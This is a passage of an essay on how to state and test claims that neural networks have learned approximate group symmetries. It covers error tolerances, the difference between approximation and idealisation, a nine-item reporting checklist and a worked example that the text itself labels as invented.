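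For a clock with N hours and a computation of n steps, the error per step must be below 180/(Nn) degrees. The tolerance is therefore inversely proportional to both the number of steps and the number of hours. On a 113-hour clock, an error of half a degree per step is already too large at the fourth step. A 12-hour clock that moves 29 degrees per step instead of 30 still gives the right answer after 12 steps, but reaches its limit after 15.

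The same reasoning works for matrices. If a fitted matrix A is within ε of an exact matrix B in operator norm, and both preserve lengths, then A applied n times is within nε of B applied n times. To see this, replace the copies of A by B one at a time. Each replacement changes the product by at most ε. If A can stretch vectors by a factor of L, the limit becomes

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With L = 1.05 and 30 steps, this is 66ε instead of 30ε, so even a slight stretch can more than halve the tolerance.

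Random errors would build up more slowly. If each step had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the total error after 30 steps would typically be about 2.7 degrees, and the network would still give the right hour 95 percent of the time after about 230 steps. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so applying the same shift repeatedly is likely to repeat the same error. Cancellation is more plausible when the shifts differ, and a researcher should measure it over long sequences before relying on it.

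A network can keep the error from building up by rounding the angle to the nearest hour after every step. Each step then starts without error, and the tolerance stays at 15 degrees however many steps there are. The half-degree error, which would exceed the tolerance after 30 steps if the network passed the angle on directly, becomes harmless in a calculation of any length. A language model does something similar when it writes down each intermediate hour and reads it back.

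## Setting the tolerance and writing the claim

The same half-degree error per step can be harmless or lead to wrong answers, depending on whether the network rounds to the nearest hour each time. No fixed percentage can therefore separate acceptable from unacceptable deviations. Norton (2012) makes the same point about science in general in *Approximation and Idealization*, where he notes that a 10 percent error may be a good approximation in one context and a serious mismatch in another.

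This does not make the tolerance arbitrary. In *An Invitation to Approximate Symmetry, with Three Applications to Intertheoretic Relations*, Fletcher (2019) objects to Joe Rosen's suggestion that the tolerance could be a matter of personal taste. Fletcher argues that the relevant kind of similarity depends on the application, including what observers can measure and how precisely. Fletcher also doubts that an application always determines a single measure of distance, which is a reason to report more than one norm.

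### Four uses

| Use | What to measure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a pattern | Fit to held-out data, next to controls and rival structures | The fit beats every control and rival by more than it varies between samples |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | How often the exact object and the network give different outputs | The error rate that the user of the predictions can accept |
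| Editing the network | Effect of an edit on the intended output and on other outputs | The edit works about as well as inserting real activations, with no more side effects |
| Guaranteeing accuracy | Margin and largest possible loss of margin, for each input | The loss is smaller than the margin on every input that the guarantee counts as correct |

A descriptive claim can tolerate large deviations from exact symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how strongly each pair of months is associated in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then replaced each association with the average for all pairs equally far apart in the year, and these averages reproduced the original values with an R² of 0.87. In the word embeddings that follow from the original associations, the median step between neighbouring months was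 31 degrees on the main circle, compared with 30 on an exact clock. On a second circle, which goes around twice a year, it was 66 degrees instead of 60. The months' positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. These deviations are small enough to say that the months form two rough circles, although shuffling is a weak control for smooth data.

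For prediction, the researcher needs to compare the outputs of the exact object and the network. If they agree on 300 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 percent of inputs of that kind. This bound does not apply to other kinds of input. A user who can accept only one error in 10,000 would need about 30,000 agreements in a row for the same confidence.

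The tolerance for an edit depends on how far it moves the activations. On a circle of months with radius 1, neighboring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months are 2 apart. A misfit of 0.1 is 19 percent of the distance when an edit moves a month to the next position, but 5 percent when it moves the month to the opposite side. A good fit doesn't ensure that an edit will work. The weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B fit a circle, but Gupta and colleagues found that moving a day halfway to the next one hardly changed the time the model predicted.

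Using the claim to guarantee correct answers requires the tightest tolerance, because the guarantee must hold in the worst case. On a twelve-hour clock with cosine logits of a single frequency, the correct answer's logit exceeds the next highest by only 0.134, so every logit must be within half that margin, 0.067, of its exact value. On a 113-hour clock, the limit is 0.0008.

Meeting the strictest tolerance does not mean meeting the others. For example, someone could guarantee the accuracy of a lookup-table network by testing every input, but if its activations contain a circle that the network doesn't use, editing that circle would not change the output.

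### When an exact name is justified

Norton distinguishes approximations from idealisations, which researchers often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of a system. An idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, whose properties describe the first one inexactly. For example, the formula v = gt is an approximation for the speed of an object falling through thin air, and an object falling in a vacuum is an idealisation that obeys the formula exactly. "These matrices compose to within 1 percent" is an approximation. "This network is a noisy version of an exactly symmetric one" introduces a second network, so the claim is true only if that network exists.

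Norton shows that a good approximation does not always come with an idealisation. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting shape is an infinite cylinder, which has a ratio of 2. So 2.36 accurately describes the ratio for very long ellipsoids, but the cylinder is a poor idealisation of them.

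If we apply Norton's distinction to networks, the same two problems can arise. The 99×99 matrices that Gowers and Hatami cut from a 100-dimensional representation nearly multiply as a representation requires, on average, but no exact 99-dimensional representation is near them. In the infinitely wide clock networks that He and colleagues analysed, the idealised network exists, but its logits are not equivariant. Stability theorems address only the first problem, the lack of an exact representation nearby.

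If an exact object does exist nearby, one view is that using its name is justified when it is a useful idealisation. Fletcher's example of isospin supports this view. In the 1930s Werner Heisenberg and Eugene Wigner treated the proton and the neutron as two states of one particle, related by a symmetry. The symmetry is only approximate because the neutron is about 0.14 percent heavier and has no electric charge. But physicists used it to make good predictions, with corrections for the differences, and to help explain the spin structure of the nucleus.

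Fletcher adds the condition that a more accurate but less symmetric theory ought to explain how and when the more symmetric one succeeds. For a network, the more accurate theory is the full set of weights, so a researcher who names an exact group should be able to say on which inputs that group gives the right predictions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, take a similar approach to theories of training. They value solvable idealised cases and prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case bounds, but they also want a theory's limits to be stated explicitly.

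Assuming an exact symmetry also makes a model simpler. Storan and colleagues measured the associations between the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. A model that assumes only that the associations stay the same when all chords move up or down together has 26 adjustable parameters and an R² of 0.830. Adding a symmetry that exchanges major and minor chords reduces the parameters to 19 and the R² to 0.822. The model with the larger symmetry predicted unseen chorales about as well as any alternative they tried, and it needed the fewest chorales to do so. It seems reasonable to call the larger symmetry a symmetry of the data, even though it is not exact.

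This view's weakness is that an idealisation can be useful for the wrong reasons. The coset explanation fitted the results of interventions, but those interventions turned out to have similar effects on a clock without useful cosets. Successful predictions are therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless rival explanations predict something else.

Wu and colleagues set a higher standard. In their view, "any rigorous mechanistic knowledge of a model's inner workings should yield a guarantee" of its performance, so researchers should bound the effect of any deviation on what the network does. They met this standard for about half of their S5 networks. *Evaluating Explanations*, which assesses interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, also favours compact proofs, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. (Louis Jaburi is an author of both papers, so this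 is not independent support.)

Using a symmetry's exact name should not require a worst-case bound. Physicists spoke of isospin symmetry without one, and requiring one would rule out almost every claim about a large language model, because nobody knows how to scale the proofs. Wu and colleagues do not require one either, and they treat a failed bound as only weak evidence against an explanation. A bound is also not sufficient, because trying every input gives a perfect bound without identifying any structure.

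A third option is to name an object that is approximate by definition, as McCracken and colleagues do with approximate cosets. Fletcher gives this a philosophical basis by defining approximate symmetry without reference to an exact one. A transformation is an approximate symmetry if it takes every state to a similar state, under whatever notion of similarity suits the application. An approximate symmetry can therefore lack an exact counterpart of the relevant kind. Quasicrystals, for instance, come very close to fivefold rotational symmetry, which is impossible in a crystal whose pattern repeats regularly.

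Under this definition, approximate symmetries need not form a group, because small errors can add up. Suppose two angles count as similar if they are within 5 degrees. A shift that misses by 1 degree is acceptable, but six such shifts in a row miss by 6 degrees, which is outside the tolerance. The researcher therefore loses the composition law that made the original claim interesting.

Approximate objects can also be too easy to adjust. *Evaluating Explanations* calls an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it improves the balance between how well it fits the data and how complex it is. An approximate coset of unspecified length fails this test, since anyone can lengthen or shorten it to suit the data. An exact cosine of frequency 11 does much better, because changing the frequency to 12 would ruin the fit. A 67-hour clock has no useful cosets, but it has an exact representation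 of frequency 11, so it doesn't need an approximate name. There is a better case for using an approximate name for the curve that language models form for historical years, because that curve is not a group representation.

A bound is the right standard for someone who wants a guarantee, but it is too strict for the other uses. For those, an exact name seems justified if the researcher has computed a nearby exact object and shown that it predicts something the alternatives do not. The researcher should also state which property the name covers. As Norton points out, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in a test of how it stacks, but not of whether it floats.

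### A form for reporting

Researchers in related areas have found that conclusions depend heavily on choices that papers often don't report. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied claims about circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. The choice of metric accounted for only 0.7 percent of the variation in circuit size but affected the resulting claim more than any other choice. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found a similar problem in automated explanations of network features and proposed a minimum reporting checklist with one entry for each source of variation. A checklist for claims of learned symmetry needs nine entries.

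1. **Group and object.** Name the group and the representation, and say whether the claim concerns the answers, the logits, the activations or the method of computation.
2. **Place in the network.** Give the layer, the token position and the subspace, with the share of variance left out and any rescaling.
3. **Input range.** List the inputs used for fitting and for testing, and any that fit badly.
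4. **Defect.** Give the norm, the maximum and the mean, and say which pairs of group elements the figures cover.
5. **Distance to the exact object.** Compute it, rather than relying on a theorem's upper limit.
6. **Theorem.** If the argument relies on one, say whether the matrices meet its conditions.
7. **Rivals and baselines.** Report how well other structures, shuffled labels and smooth data without the symmetry fit.
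8. **Effect of the residual.** Give the results of replacing the activations with the exact object and of keeping only the residual.
9. **Share of training runs that fit.** State the criterion for fitting as well as the number of runs.

Several of these have precedents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting unexplained variance, analysing the inputs that an explanation covers poorly, and measuring agreement between random seeds. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers that made causal claims and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind those claims. They want authors to state these assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed.

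The residual is worth examining even when it has little effect, because it may contain additional exact structure. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found that the sphere was the first part of a larger pattern that also included finer waves over the sky, much as the months form a second circle. These waves appeared in the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first three-dimensional part matched the stars' true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and the next set of waves matched its predicted form with a similarity of 0.73. Shuffling the stars reduced these values to 0.12 and 0.17. "The model represents the sky as a sphere" was a fair description of three dimensions, but it left out the structure in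 the residual.

A claim can still be false after the form is completed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute over permutation networks to argue for shared auditing guidelines, including null baselines and the reporting of negative cases, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The dispute supports this warning, because the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain had passed both of the earlier tests.

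### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a small language model and writes:

*"The model has learned the cyclic group of order twelve and does calendar arithmetic by rotating the months around a circle."*

The model, researcher and results below are invented. The researcher fitted a rotation for each shift on eight starting months and held out the other four. Holding out months matters because the twelve steps around a circle always add up to a full turn, so a rotation fitted to all twelve months will have almost exactly the right angle even if the months are unevenly spaced.

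The rotations for shifts of 1, 4, 7 and 10 months were 4 degrees too large, and those for 2, 5, 8 and 11 months were 1 degree too small. The others were exact. The worst violation comes from composing two one-month shifts. Together they rotate the circle by 68 degrees, but the fitted two-month shift rotates it by 59. This 9-degree difference is a defect of 0.16.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Group and object | Shifts of the twelve-month clock; rotations of frequency 1; a claim about activations |
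| Place in the network | Layer 12, at the month's name; first two principal components, whitened; 39 percent of the variance left out |
| Input range | Twelve English month names in 20 sentence patterns; error on held-out months 13 percent of the circle's radius |
| Defect | Operator norm; maximum 0.16, mean 0.04, over all 144 pairs of shifts |
| Distance to the exact object | 0.07 |
| Theorem | Grove, Karcher and Ruh; the defect is below their limit of 0.37 for 2×2 matrices, which guarantees a distance of at most 0.21 |
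| Rivals and baselines | A single wave around the year explains 99 percent of the variance in the plane, compared with 87 percent for a random walk and 98 percent for word embeddings |
| Effect of the residual | Of 144 calendar questions, the model answers 130 correctly, 104 with the exact circle alone and 31 with the residual alone; the exact circle preserves 109 of its original answers |
| Share of training runs that fit | 7 of 10 have a defect below 0.2 |

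The fitted rotations are close to an exact representation, and the researcher doesn't need the theorem to show this because the computed distance is only a third of the theorem's limit. But the sentence makes a much stronger claim. Word embeddings, which do no arithmetic, have almost as good a circle. Keeping only the exact circle loses 26 correct answers, and keeping only the residual gives more than the 12 correct answers expected from guessing, so the model also uses information outside the plane. No experiment tested whether the model rotates anything.

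Adding "may" to the original sentence would not fix this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which compares the strength of 186 interpretability claims with the methods behind them, classes "may encode" as the same type of claim as its unhedged version, only with reduced confidence. The researcher should instead make a different claim:

*"In layer 12, the twelve month names lie near a circle, and rotations fitted to eight of them are within 0.07 (operator norm) of an exact representation of the twelve-month clock. The model's answers to calendar questions depend partly on this circle: replacing the activations with exact points preserves 109 of 144 answers. Seven of ten training runs have a similar circle. Word embeddings do too, and we have not tested whether the model computes by rotation."*

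A shorter abstract could say that the months lie near a circle on which the model's answers partly depend. Either version is accurate enough to describe the pattern. Predictions of the model's answers from the circle would be wrong about a quarter of the time, which few users could accept. The researcher has not yet tried moving one month to another's position, so there is no basis yet for relying on the circle for editing, and no bound to support a guarantee.
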